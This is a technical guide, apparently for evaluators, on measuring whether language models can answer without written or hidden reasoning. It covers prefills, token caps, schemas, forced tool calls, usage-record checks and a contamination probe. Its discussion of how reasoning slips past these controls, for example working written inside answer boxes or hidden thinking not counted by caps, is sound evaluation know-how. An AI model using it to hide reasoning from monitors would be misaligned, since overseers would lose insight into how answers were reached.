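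The pattern varies by model. Qwen3-4B's rate of bare answers was nearly as low in the humanities (36.8 per cent) as in STEM (34.3 per cent). Much of this came from its low rates in professional law (11.5 per cent) and moral scenarios (zero), which together make up about half of the humanities questions. Qwen3-32B gave bare answers to almost all of the questions in those two subjects. A tester should therefore run a pilot on the model and subjects that the test will use.

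### "Think step by step" with the switch off

This phrase brings back visible reasoning, which sometimes improves the score. When Lei and colleagues added it, Qwen3-32B's ETR on StrategyQA fell from 100 to 6.0 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 71.3 to 75.7. On BoolQ, its ETR fell to 38.3 per cent and its accuracy barely changed.

Ready-made benchmark prompts often contain a phrase of this kind or ask the model to explain its answer. Testers need to remove these instructions, because turning thinking off does not cancel them.

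### The same question in three forms

BoolQ and MATH differ in much more than their answer space, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the format. Lei and colleagues therefore took questions with numerical answers from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and put them in three formats, all tested with thinking off. The model chose from the original options in the first, accepted or rejected a proposed answer in the second, and gave the number without seeing any candidates in the third.

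| Model | Measure | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | ETR | 10.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | accuracy | 77.8% | 78.9% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | ETR | 3.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | accuracy | 72.1% | 81.2% | 50.3% |

For Qwen3-32B, changing the format to yes/no was enough to raise the share of bare answers from about a tenth to well over half. The judge found explicit reasoning in 87.0 per cent of the model's multiple-choice replies, 36.9 per cent of its yes/no replies and 90.1 per cent of its open-ended replies. Qwen3-4B also gave more bare answers in the yes/no format, but still wrote something extra in most of its replies. Adding the strict instruction to the yes/no version raised the share of bare answers to at least 99 per cent for both models. Accuracy then fell to 69.6 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 60.4 per cent for Qwen3-4B, not far above the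 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Choosing an answer format

Yes/no questions work best for getting as many bare answers as possible, followed by multiple choice. However, proposing an answer changes the task. To answer "17 × 24 + 9 = ?", a model has to produce 417. It can reject 418 without computing 408, by checking only the last digits, because 7 × 4 ends in 8 and 8 + 9 ends in 7. Wrong proposals and wrong multiple-choice options should therefore be ones that a quick check does not rule out, such as 397 or 437, which have the right last digit and roughly the right size.

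Yes/no questions are also easier to guess. A random guess is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time with four options. Qwen3-32B's 78.9 per cent on the yes/no version is therefore a weaker result than its 77.8 per cent on multiple choice.

Some models are also biased towards one of the two answers. When Lei and colleagues turned a broader set of MMLU questions into proposals, Qwen3-4B with thinking off accepted 65.5 per cent of the true ones and rejected 81.6 per cent of the false ones. Under the strict instruction, the figures were 52.9 and 85.2 per cent. Qwen3-32B with thinking off had no such bias, at 81.1 and 81.2 per cent. Testers should use equal numbers of true and false proposals and report the accuracy for each separately.

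Open-ended questions avoid these problems, and a tester must use them to claim that a model can work out a number unaided. But with only the thinking mode turned off, neither Qwen3 model gave a bare answer to any of these questions, so the tester also needs a way to control the visible reply.

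## Prefilling the answer

A prefill is text that the tester places at the start of the model's reply. If the prefill is "The answer is", the model can no longer open with "Let's work this out step by step", and the most natural way to continue the sentence is with an answer.

Prefilling works because nothing in the text shows who wrote each token. A passage counts as part of the model's reply only because it comes after the marker that opens the model's turn, so the tester can write words there too.

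### Where the words have to go

For Qwen3, the tester generates the prompt with thinking off, so that it ends with an empty thinking block, and adds "The answer is" after the block. No end-of-turn marker follows. The thinking block has to be closed before the prefill begins. Some templates end the prompt with the marker that opens the block, and if the tester adds the prefill straight after that marker, "The answer is" becomes the start of the hidden reasoning. The model could then reason for thousands of tokens.

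Software for running open-weight models normally closes each message and opens a new turn for the model, which prevents the model from continuing a prefill. Huawei Cloud, which hosts such models, tells users of its OpenAI-compatible interface to set "continue_final_message" to true, so that the last message stays unfinished, and "add_generation_prompt" to false, so that no new turn begins. If a tester forgets these settings, the model receives "The answer is" as a finished reply and is prompted to write another. The tester can check for this mistake by printing the formatted prompt, which should end with the prefill.

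With a commercial API, the tester sends a list of messages, each labeled with a role, and the provider applies the template. The last message normally has the role "user". To prefill, the tester adds a message with the role "assistant", the usual label for the model, containing the opening words of the answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* demonstrates this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though several newer commercial models no longer accept prefilled answers. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* also requires a flag named "prefix" on the last message and a separate web address for the request.

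An API may accept a prefill while thinking is turned on. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, for example, describes a field for the chain of thought that goes with a prefilled message in thinking mode. The tester therefore has to turn thinking off in the same request.

The same words at the end of the user's message are only an instruction, because they come before the marker that opens the model's turn. When Lei and colleagues put them there, none of Qwen3-32B's replies on GSM8K or MATH contained only the answer. With a true prefill, 88 per cent did on a sample from the same two benchmarks.

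### What the prefill did to accuracy

Lei and colleagues ended their prefill with an open answer box, a LaTeX command that mathematics benchmarks use to mark the final answer, so the model had to write the answer and then a closing brace. They gave each of four models 5,687 questions with thinking off and scored only the contents of the first box.

Mean accuracy was lower with the prefill than with thinking turned off and nothing added. It fell from 83.85 to 74.66 per cent on yes/no questions, from 77.68 to 59.93 on multiple choice, and from 83.78 to 32.76 on open-ended questions. The results for individual models show that the means are misleading for yes/no questions. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy with thinking off, weighted to match the mix of questions in the prefill run, and the second is accuracy with the prefill. The first figures for DeepSeek are approximate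 because they are calculated from the published means.

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4 → 77.0 | 65.1 → 55.4 | 79.5 → 18.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.0 → 81.6 | 75.9 → 68.1 | 82.9 → 33.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.3 → 84.1 | 82.2 → 72.8 | 85.6 → 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 83 → 56.0 | about 86 → 43.5 | about 87 → 38.3 |

No Qwen model lost as much as half a point on yes/no questions. About a quarter of the 9-point fall in the mean comes from a change in the questions. With thinking off, the two smaller Qwen models answered the full benchmarks, where a much larger share of the questions come from BoolQ, the easier benchmark. Nearly all the rest comes from DeepSeek, which left 28 per cent of its yes/no boxes without a usable answer. Lei and colleagues scored these as wrong.

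The comparison has other flaws. The prefill runs used a different version of DeepSeek, a higher token limit for the two smaller Qwen models, and a local copy of Qwen3-235B instead of the API. But these differences are very unlikely to explain losses of 45 to 61 points on open-ended questions.

### How prefilled replies go wrong

The most common failure is reasoning after the answer. Qwen3-235B answered a question about a pear in water with "no", then explained that pears float because they are less dense than water. Qwen3-4B did the same on almost every open-ended question. Only 1 per cent of its replies contained nothing but the answer, and the judge found explicit reasoning in 98.9 per cent. This is harmless for an immediate-answer test, because the model generates text from left to right and an explanation can't affect an answer that precedes it. Under a prefill, a low Empty-Thinking Rate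 (ETR) therefore shows that the model kept writing, but not that it reasoned before it answered.

The later reasoning sometimes changes the answer. Qwen3-235B's first answer was that a crab could stretch out on a king-size mattress, but its reply went on to compare the crab's leg span with the mattress and corrected the answer to "no". In 6.3 per cent of all replies, a later boxed answer differed from the first, though some of these differed only in notation. Scoring programs written for ordinary replies often take the last answer, as Lei and colleagues did in their other five modes. Under a prefill, such a program would credit the model for an answer it reached by writing out its reasoning.

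The model can also reason inside the box. On one GSM8K problem, Qwen3-235B filled it with "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160". This is the same fault as replying "408 + 9 = 417" when asked for 17 × 24 + 9. Lei and colleagues can't detect it with their measures, because they delete the whole first box before checking for other text. They don't report how often it happened. Qwen3-235B's ETR of 94.5 per cent on open-ended questions is therefore an upper limit on its share of bare answers, and its accuracy of 40.7 per cent may include problems it worked out in writing.

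The remaining failures are malformed boxes. DeepSeek left one box empty and wrote "no, because Hawaii is a U.S. state" after it. In another, it wrote "B" but never closed the box. The four models produced 877 empty boxes, 532 unclosed ones and 447 with no readable answer, and all but two of these 1,856 replies came from DeepSeek. Scoring them as wrong treats a formatting error as if the model didn't know the answer. Counting only its usable boxes, DeepSeek was right on about 77 per cent of yes/no questions, 81 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 50 per cent of open-ended ones. That isn't a fair estimate either, since the questions with usable boxes may have been easier. A tester should report malformed answers separately and decide before the run whether to count a lone "B" in an unclosed box, which probably should count because nothing comes before it.

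### Scoring the first answer

Evaluators usually deal with reasoning after the answer, and with later corrections, by scoring the first answer and stopping generation where it ends. DeepSeek gives an example of how to stop generation for code, in which the prefill opens a code block and a stop setting ends the reply at the block's closing marker, so no explanation can follow.

When the answer is in a box, stopping the reply at the first closing brace may lose half of an answer that contains a LaTeX fraction, because the fraction has braces of its own. The tester can instead let the model finish, then cut the reply with a program that matches each opening brace to its closing brace. This doesn't change the model's first answer, and it keeps the full reply available for inspection.

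This rule misses reasoning inside the box, because that reasoning comes before the end of the first answer. Searching the box for equals signs and operators will find most worked sums, and limiting the answer to one token prevents them when the answers are short enough. The rule also doesn't address hidden reasoning before the reply or empty boxes.

### Inability or an unfamiliar format

The large loss on open-ended questions may mean that the models can't do these problems without written steps. Lei and colleagues lean towards this explanation, since producing an answer from nothing should take more computation than checking a proposed one. Ward and colleagues offer some support. They find that the length of tasks models can do without a chain of thought has doubled about half as often as the length of software tasks they can do with one. In their view, most of the gains since GPT-4 have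 come from written reasoning, not from more reasoning in a single forward pass. If so, a model that can't write out its reasoning should do much worse. However, an unfamiliar format would have lowered Ward and colleagues' estimates too.

The models may instead be doing badly because the format is unlike their training data. Qwen3's training paired empty thinking blocks with ordinary replies, so replies that go straight to a boxed number would have been rare. DeepSeek's results show that a format can spoil replies regardless of how hard the question is. It left nearly half of its multiple-choice boxes unusable, although it only had to write a letter and a closing brace. The cause could be as trivial as where the prefill stops. If a model usually writes the opening brace and the next character as one token, a prefill that ends on the brace creates a token sequence that was rare in its training.

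Prefilling itself seems to reduce accuracy very little, at least for Qwen3-32B. On multiple choice, this model gave bare answers to at least 99 per cent of questions under both the prefill and the strict instruction. Its accuracy was 68.1 per cent with the prefill and 69.2 per cent with the instruction, compared with 75.9 per cent with thinking off and nothing added. Since the model writes its own opening under the instruction, the loss seems to come from the missing text rather than the prefilled words. This comparison doesn't settle the matter for open-ended questions, and it can't show whether the model is unused to bare answers of any kind.

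A tester can separate the two explanations with a few extra runs:

- **Solved examples in the same format.** *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, an online post about mathematics without a chain of thought, puts ten solved problems before each question, each as a pair of user and assistant messages. If accuracy climbs over the first few examples and then levels off, the format was probably holding the model back. Because these examples come from the same dataset as the question, they may also teach the task. Examples with easy, unrelated questions would teach only the format.
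- **Very easy questions.** A model that can't put 13 in the box when asked for 6 + 7 has a problem with the format.
- **Working supplied by the tester.** If the question states that 17 × 24 = 408 and the model still can't complete the prefill with 417, missing steps are a poor explanation.

Lei and colleagues ran none of these checks under the prefill. Their 32.76 per cent is the models' accuracy in one format. The models' ability to answer without writing out any reasoning could well be higher, although any working inside the boxes would have raised the figure.

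### The Zero-CoT Probe

A correct immediate answer may also come from memory. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) use prefills to detect this. Their Zero-CoT Probe tests for data contamination, meaning that a benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. They argue that written reasoning hides contamination, because a model that can work out the answer can get it right without having memorised it. With full reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math scored 95.8 per cent on GSM8K questions from its own training data and 96.2 per cent on new versions of them.

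The probe compares two sets of questions under the same prefill, "The final answer is:" followed by an open box. One set is the original benchmark, and the other is a version in which a language model has reworded each question and changed its numbers while keeping the logic. For example, one original question asks for the average number of pages in six books that make a stack 12 inches thick, at 80 pages to the inch (the answer is 160). The new version has five notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch (270). Two other models had to agree that each new question and its solution were correct. Human raters also checked 100 new questions from each of two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they found 99 correct and judged over 90 to be as difficult as the originals.

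The results show how much memory can add to an immediate-answer score.

| Model | Questions | Original | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH, in its training data | 37.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH, in its training data | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1K, published after its training | 16.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K, published after its training | 23.3% | 22.2% |

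Both sets use the same prefill, so an unfamiliar format can't easily explain the gaps on MATH. The score on the new numbers is more useful for measuring latent computation, because the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

Lan and colleagues convert the p-value *p* of the gap into a Contamination Confidence, which expresses the strength of the evidence. For *p* below about 0.37, the confidence is B / (B + 1), where B = −1 / (e · *p* · ln *p*). This is an upper bound on the probability of contamination, assuming even odds beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, so the probability of contamination is at most 71 per cent. With no evidence, the confidence is 0.5.

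With open-weight models, the probe can score a question without generating any text. After the prefill, the software reads the probability that the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer, or averages the probabilities of all the answer's tokens while feeding in the correct earlier ones. This avoids malformed boxes and late corrections, and it prevents the model from writing its working in the box. A model that was about to write "17 × 24" there gives a low probability to "4". But a high probability doesn't prove that the model can produce the full answer, because the first digit of 417 is easy to estimate and feeding in the correct digits helps with the later ones.

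Comparing probabilities reveals a gap with fewer questions than comparing accuracy does. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a Qwen3 model scored 29.4 per cent on the original questions and 26.0 per cent on the new versions, which gave a confidence of only 0.715 in the gap. The average probability of the first correct token fell from 0.339 to 0.251, which gave a confidence above 0.998. There was no sign of a gap on GSM8K. Half of Lei and colleagues' open-ended questions came from MATH, so memorisation may have raised the Qwen3 scores on those questions.

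Lan and colleagues could not prefill the closed GPT models, so they added an instruction to the user's message to give only the boxed answer. GPT-5.1 skipped the chain of thought on at least 98.6 per cent of MATH-500 questions and on all of GSM8K, and the API reported no reasoning tokens in any of these replies. GPT-4o complied on 94.2 per cent of the original MATH-500 questions and 92.8 per cent of the new versions. It therefore reasoned slightly more often on the new versions, but this would, if anything, have narrowed the gap between its scores on the original and new questions (38.0 and 32.9 per cent), so it doesn't undermine the finding of contamination.

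Still, an instruction works only as long as the model follows it, and Lan and colleagues warn that it may become less effective as developers optimise models for step-by-step reasoning. Using two different controls also makes it hard to compare models. On GSM8K, the Qwen3 model scored 27.8 per cent with a prefill and GPT-5.1 scored 54.9 per cent with an instruction. Some of that gap may come from the difference in controls, and a tester could estimate how much by also running the Qwen3 model with the instruction.

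## Limiting the reply to one token or a fixed format

A token cap limits how many tokens the model may generate in one reply. With a cap of one, the software stops the model after a single token, so if that token is the answer, the model wrote nothing before it. A one-token cap is the strongest control on the output because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction or on habits it learned in training.

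However, the cap can't make the model answer. If the model was about to write "Let's work this out", the tester gets "Let". The tester still needs the thinking switch, an instruction or a prefill to make the answer come first. The guarantee also holds only if the answer is a single token for the model in question and the provider counts hidden tokens towards the cap and enforces it.

### Answers that fit in one token

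Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI's public encodings for GPT-4 and GPT-4o put up to three digits in one token, while Qwen's tokenizers split every number into single digits.

| Answer | Tokens in GPT-4o | Tokens in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 417 | 1 | 3 |
| 5535 | 2 | 4 |

If the reply is limited to one token, Qwen3 can at best answer 17 × 24 + 9 with "4", the first digit of 417, because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Such fragments are easy to mistake for full answers. GPT-4o's tokenizer can fit three digits in one token, so if the model would have written 4170, the limit cuts the reply to "417" and the wrong answer is scored as correct.

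Option letters are single tokens in nearly every tokenizer, but "A" and "I" are also English words. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so a one-token reply of "I" could be the ninth option or the start of "I think". Labels from 0 to 9 avoid this problem. A tester who uses letters can run a pilot with a cap of about 20 tokens and check that the model stops after the letter.

A space, a line break or the asterisks that mark bold text can also use up the single token. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* recommends the Tokenizer tool or the tiktoken library for exact counts. If a provider doesn't publish its tokenizer, the tester can turn thinking off, ask the model to repeat each possible answer under the cap, and keep the answers it repeats in full.

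### What the cap counts

Providers differ in whether hidden reasoning counts towards the token cap, and the same setting can work differently for two models on one platform. The entries for Alibaba Cloud, which hosts Qwen and other companies' models, come from its *DashScope API Reference*.

| API and models | Setting | Counts hidden reasoning | Limits on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | max_output_tokens | yes | minimum of 16 |
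| Anthropic | max_tokens | yes | strict limit |
| Alibaba Cloud, most models | max_tokens | no | none stated |
| Alibaba Cloud, qwen4-max, GLM-5.3 and several DeepSeek V4 models | max_tokens | yes | none stated |
| Alibaba Cloud, GLM-5.2 | max_tokens | only if the request sets no thinking budget | none stated |
| Alibaba Cloud, many newer models | max_completion_tokens | yes | may be off by up to 10 tokens |

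If a tester leaves thinking on and sets "max_tokens" to 1 for a model of the kind in the third row, the model can reason at length in the hidden channel and then give a one-token answer. The visible reply then looks as if the test worked. Alibaba Cloud plans to retire "max_tokens" and recommends "max_completion_tokens" for thinking models. But that setting can be off by up to 10 tokens, so a cap of 1 might let 11 through.

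Some Qwen models also have a thinking budget, a separate cap on hidden reasoning. According to Qwen's developer documentation, a model that reaches this budget stops thinking and answers immediately. A small budget limits thinking but doesn't disable it, and the minimum for qwen4-max is 1. Setting that model's effort to "none" does disable thinking, so testers don't need to rely on a small budget for it.

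OpenAI's API doesn't allow a one-token cap because the minimum is 16, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. Sixteen tokens are enough to write out a step such as "408 + 9 = 417", and hidden reasoning can also fit within that limit. In *Gpt-5.6*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user called Ben_B lists a request to GPT-5.6 for a chess move with only 11 reported reasoning tokens. A 16-token cap prevents long reasoning, but testers still need to turn thinking off separately.

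OpenAI's count also includes non-visible formatting tokens. In the forum post *GPT-5 on "minimal"*, a reply contained 499 tokens of text, but the API counted 508 and reported none as reasoning. Formatting probably accounts for the other nine. If some of these tokens come before the answer, a one-token cap would return nothing even from a model that answers immediately.

### Reading empty and incomplete replies

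A reasoning model often reaches a small token cap before its visible answer begins. OpenAI then returns the status "incomplete" with the reason "max_output_tokens", and the customer pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no visible reply. To avoid this, OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens when developers first try these models. Anthropic returns the stop reason "max_tokens", often with truncated or missing text.

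| Visible reply | Reported reasoning | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| the whole answer | none | a possible immediate answer |
| the whole answer | some | the model reasoned first, and the cap was too loose or didn't cover hidden tokens |
| a fragment, such as "4" or "Let" | none | the answer is longer than the cap, or the model began with other text |
| nothing | about as many tokens as the cap | hidden reasoning used up the cap, or the API withheld an unfinished answer |
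| an error message | not applicable | the API doesn't accept this cap or this setting |

A valid one-token answer will usually come with a notice that the reply hit its limit, because the limit leaves no room for the end-of-turn marker. The notice alone is not a reason to reject the answer.

OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, may withhold answers that a token cap cuts off. In the forum thread *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a user set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none" and asked for an explanation of relativity. Without a cap, the model replied normally and the API reported no reasoning tokens. With a cap of 100 tokens, the reply was empty and the API reported 100 reasoning tokens. The user concluded that the cap overrode the effort setting, but another participant argued that Chat Completions doesn't deliver unfinished replies and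 labels all their tokens as reasoning.

The tests in *GPT-5 on "minimal"* support the second explanation. With caps of 400 and 600 tokens, GPT-5 returned nothing and the API counted every token as reasoning. With a cap of 700, the same request produced the 508-token reply with no reported reasoning. GPT-5 is unlikely to have used 600 tokens to reason about a request it could answer without reasoning. These are single runs by one user, who noted that the request sometimes finished under the cap of 600. But a user in the thread *Announcing GPT-5.1 in the API* describes the same pattern for GPT-5.1, with all 60 tokens counted as reasoning under a cap of 60.

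So an empty reply on Chat Completions isn't proof that the model reasoned. The tester can repeat the request with a higher token cap. If a short reply then arrives with a reasoning count of zero, the first count probably came from an unfinished answer that was mislabeled as reasoning. The Responses API seems safer, since a participant in the GPT-5.4 thread found that, with effort at "none" and a cap of 100, it returned ordinary text and reported no reasoning. OpenAI's staff said in the thread that engineers were looking into the problem.

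Empty replies can also bias the results. When Claude runs in adaptive mode with a small token cap, it is likely to answer only the requests it classifies as simple enough to skip thinking, so accuracy on the answered questions is measured on an easy subset of the test. The tester's method of scoring empty replies can change the result considerably.

### Testing that the cap binds

Before the test, a tester can check that the cap works by using the same settings to send a request whose reply is certain to exceed it, such as "Write out the numbers from 1 to 500 in words". The reply should stop after the first token or the first few words. If the whole list arrives, the API or the tester's own software has ignored the limit. A user of vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, reports in the 2026 vLLM forum post *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM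 0.18.0* that a cap on Qwen3.5-9B's thinking had no effect.

Asking for a long list tests only whether the cap limits visible text. To find out whether the cap also counts hidden tokens, the tester can turn thinking on, set a cap of a few hundred tokens and give the model a hard problem with a short answer. If it does, the model will usually reach the cap before it answers. A complete answer with thousands of reported reasoning tokens means the cap doesn't cover them.

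The usage record needs careful reading here. In the *Gpt-5.6* thread, a user called dogleg gave GPT-5.6 a cap of 16,384. The model stopped with no visible answer and exactly 16,384 reported reasoning tokens, as it should have done, but the same record gave its total output as 273,250 tokens. Participants worked out a likely cause. The reasoning came in 32 items, and the record seems to add the running total again after each one. With 512 tokens per item, this gives

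512 × (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 270,336,

which is within about 1 per cent of the reported total. Ben_B had first taken totals above the cap as evidence that the API wasn't enforcing it, and withdrew the claim after seeing dogleg's result. His own timings also fit the smaller count, since the inflated total for his largest request would have required the model to generate about 2,000 tokens a second. A tester should therefore compare the cap with the reasoning count and the status of the reply, and not rely on the total output alone.

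### Probabilities of the first token

Some APIs return the probabilities used to pick each token. On request, OpenAI's Responses API can list up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities. Raising *e* to the power of a log probability gives the ordinary probability. A tester should first check that the chosen model and settings return these values.

Suppose the first token after a four-option question has these probabilities: 0.40 for B, 0.20 for C, 0.05 each for A and D, and 0.30 for "The". The four letters total 0.70, and dividing by that total gives B a probability of 0.57 among the four options, so B is the model's immediate answer. Without the probabilities, the tester would get only "The" in about three runs out of ten and learn nothing about the answer from those runs.

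The remaining 0.30 is also informative. When much of the probability falls on words that open a sentence, the model seldom answers this kind of question immediately, and the letter it ranks highest may differ from the answer it would reach after writing a sentence. The tester should report the letters' combined probability alongside the accuracy. If the tokenizer has separate tokens for "B" with and without a leading space, the tester should add their probabilities.

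This method also works despite the 16-token minimum, because later tokens cannot affect the probabilities for the first token. For the same reason, a tester who has ruled out hidden reasoning can let the model write 16 tokens and score only the first. A one-token cap gives stronger evidence than cutting the reply afterwards only because the cap can also exclude hidden tokens.

If the model reasoned in the hidden channel, the probabilities for its first visible token depend on that reasoning, so they don't show what it could answer immediately. The first token also isn't enough to judge an answer that is a long number, as with the Zero-CoT Probe.

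### Structured output and grammars

Many answers are too long for one token. For these, a tester can restrict the form of the reply instead of its length. With structured output, the tester supplies a schema describing the fields that a JSON reply must contain. Software for open-weight models often accepts a grammar, a more general set of rules for permitted text. Before the model generates each token, the software removes every candidate that would break the rules.

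For the sum 17 × 24 + 9, the schema could require one field called "answer" that holds an integer. The model can reply {"answer": 417}, but it can't write "408 + 9 = 417", because the rules don't allow a plus sign. Unlike a prefilled answer box, a strict schema prevents the model from writing its working in the answer or leaving the field empty. A reply can still end early if it reaches the token cap.

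If a schema has a free-text field before the answer, the model can reason there. Developers often put an "explanation" field in that position, and a model will readily write "17 × 24 = 408" in it. An explanation after the answer is harmless, provided the model writes the fields in that order. A setting that guarantees only valid JSON isn't enough, since the model can still add a "steps" field. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the schema should list the permitted answers.

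None of this stops hidden reasoning, which normally happens before the software applies the schema. Anthropic's *Thinking* recommends structured output for several models that always have thinking on, so structured output and thinking evidently work together. The user who reported the vLLM problem was extracting JSON from images of documents, and on some pages the model used all its allowed tokens on thinking and never produced the JSON. The tester therefore also has to turn thinking off.

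With an open-weight model, the tester can apply a grammar from the first token, which prevents the model from opening a thinking block. Software for reasoning models may instead apply the grammar only after the block closes. If the chat template has already opened the block, a grammar applied from the first token forces the model to write its answer inside it. Printing the raw tokens, including the thinking-block markers, shows which of these happened.

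A grammar also forces a model to answer when it was about to write something else. In the four-option example, restricting the reply to letters would hide the 0.30 probability of "The". The model might also do worse in an unfamiliar format, as it might with a prefill. Fixed text such as `{"answer":` meets the strict condition as long as the tester reports it.

### Forced tool calls

A tester can also fix the form of the answer with a tool call. The tester defines a tool, such as "submit_answer", gives it a single integer field and uses the "tool_choice" setting to make the model call it. The tool doesn't have to do anything, since the tester only reads the number in the call.

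Anthropic states that when Claude models that support forced tool calls are made to call a tool, the response starts with the call and has no thinking block. When Anthropic only hides the thinking text, it still returns a block with an empty text field, so a missing block is better evidence than an empty one that no hidden reasoning took place. Forced calls work with adaptive thinking but not with the older manual mode, in which the developer sets a thinking budget.

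A forced call with a narrow answer field should produce an immediate answer from some models that always have thinking on. Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Mythos Preview reject requests to disable thinking, but they aren't on Anthropic's list of models that reject forced calls. This is an inference from two separate rules in the documentation, as Anthropic doesn't describe forced calls as a way to run such tests. A tester should run a pilot and check the complete response and the usage record before relying on it. The method won't work on several newer Claude models, which reject forced calls altogether.

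The tool's answer field needs the same care as a schema, because the model can put its working in a field that accepts free text. If the model calls the tool twice, it might answer 408 in the first call and 417 in the second, so the tester should score only the first. The test should also have only one step, because Claude Fable 5 can write short notes about its progress between tool calls.

Other providers may treat forced calls differently. The reseller APIYI lists forcing a call with thinking on as a common cause of errors on Qwen3.8-Max. OpenAI's API also has a "tool_choice" setting, but its documentation doesn't state that forcing a call skips reasoning, so a tester shouldn't assume it does.

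The tool format may itself change how well a model answers. Testers can check this with Claude Sonnet 5, which accepts forced calls and lets them turn thinking off. With thinking off, they can give it the same questions twice, once through forced calls and once as plain requests for a bare number. The gap between the two scores gives a rough idea of how much the tool format might raise or lower the scores of models that can be tested only through forced calls.

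## Checking whether hidden reasoning took place

After setting all the controls, a tester still needs to confirm that they worked, because a reply of "417" looks the same whether or not the model wrote 408 in a hidden channel. The best evidence is the provider's count of reasoning tokens. The other checks, roughly from strongest to weakest, are the presence of a thinking block, the gap between billed and visible tokens, the response time, and the score on control questions, which the model shouldn't be able to answer immediately. Response time and control questions are weak evidence about any single reply, but they are the only checks that don't rely on the provider's records.

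### Reasoning-token counts

An API normally returns a usage record with each reply, listing the billed tokens. OpenAI's record includes the number of reasoning tokens, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a similar field called "thinking_tokens". Anthropic's sample record shows 348 output tokens, of which 312 are thinking, leaving about 36 for the reply. An immediate-answer trial with figures like these has failed, even if the visible reply is short.

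A reasoning count of zero is good evidence only if the response actually contains that field. Many programs substitute zero for a missing field, so an unreported count looks the same as no reasoning. According to OpenAI, whether the usage details include a reasoning count depends on the endpoint and the model. Anthropic sends the breakdown only in the final event of a streamed reply, so a program that stops reading once it has the answer misses it. The sample response in Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje* contains the field with a value of 0, which suggests that the API reports zero explicitly. A tester should save the raw record of every trial and also send a hard question with thinking turned on. If that request doesn't return a large count, a zero from the same setup isn't evidence that the model did no reasoning.

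Very small token counts are ambiguous. Anthropic's *Messages* says that the count includes the markers around the thinking block and may be off by a few tokens, so a count of three or four might come from an empty block. But a few hidden tokens are also enough to write 408, so under the strict condition the tester should reject the trial.

Large reasoning-token counts can mislead too. In the forum post *Reasoning_effort”: “none" is not being respected (gpt 5.1)*, a user reports requesting eight replies to one prompt from GPT-5.1, with effort set to "none" and a cap of 100 tokens per reply. All eight replies were empty, and the usage record showed 800 reasoning tokens, so the user concluded that the model had ignored the setting. But 800 is exactly eight times the cap, and the request went through Chat Completions, which seems to count unfinished replies as reasoning. The model may therefore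 have been writing eight ordinary answers that were cut off at the cap. The report is unconfirmed and doesn't include a run with a higher cap to settle the question.

The reasoning count also covers only the current reply. If a tester asks several questions in one conversation, the model may still read hidden reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use available reasoning from earlier turns by default, and on most recent Claude models Anthropic keeps earlier thinking blocks in context when the tester sends them back. A model that worked out 408 in one turn could therefore use it in the next with a count of zero, so each trial needs a new conversation.

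### Empty and missing thinking blocks

When Claude thinks before answering, the API returns one or more "thinking" blocks before the text, and Anthropic advises developers to check for these blocks to confirm that thinking was active. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and all Claude 5 models, the text inside these blocks is empty by default, even though the model has done the thinking and Anthropic charges for all of it. In one of Anthropic's examples, an empty block comes before the reply "The answer is 12,231." A program that checked only for thinking text would wrongly treat this answer as immediate, so it should count the blocks regardless of their contents. It should also count "redacted_thinking" blocks, which contain reasoning that Anthropic withholds for safety reasons.

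Testers can ask for a readable summary of the thinking, but a different model writes it, and no setting returns the original. The summary may help explain why a control failed, but the presence of a thinking block is enough to reject the trial.

A missing thinking block is fairly good evidence that the model did no hidden reasoning when the tester uses Anthropic's API directly. In adaptive mode, the API returns no block if the model skips thinking, whatever the display setting. The evidence is weaker if the reply has passed through other software, since a library or reseller may lose the block when converting the reply to another format.

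OpenAI's Responses API returns hidden reasoning as a "reasoning" item in its output list and includes a summary only on request. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks for the capital of France with reasoning effort set to low. The response includes a reasoning item, and its summary describes the model considering whether to mention the city's charm. So low effort can still produce hidden reasoning, even on a question that needs none.

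### Billed tokens against visible tokens

If the usage record has no reasoning count, the tester can compare the number of output tokens billed with the number in the visible reply. A bill of 150 tokens for a reply of "417" almost certainly includes hidden reasoning. Anthropic bills the same amount whether it shows or hides the thinking text, so this check works either way.

Small gaps are harder to interpret because the billed token count also includes formatting tokens. OpenAI warns that their number varies with the model and the structure of the response, and Anthropic counts some output tokens even for an empty reply. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a forum user reports that the 4-token reply "Hello, world!" was recorded as 214 output tokens, 192 of them reasoning. That leaves 18 tokens that were neither visible text nor reported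 reasoning. A gap of that size could hide the whole step "17 × 24 = 408", which takes fewer than 18 tokens.

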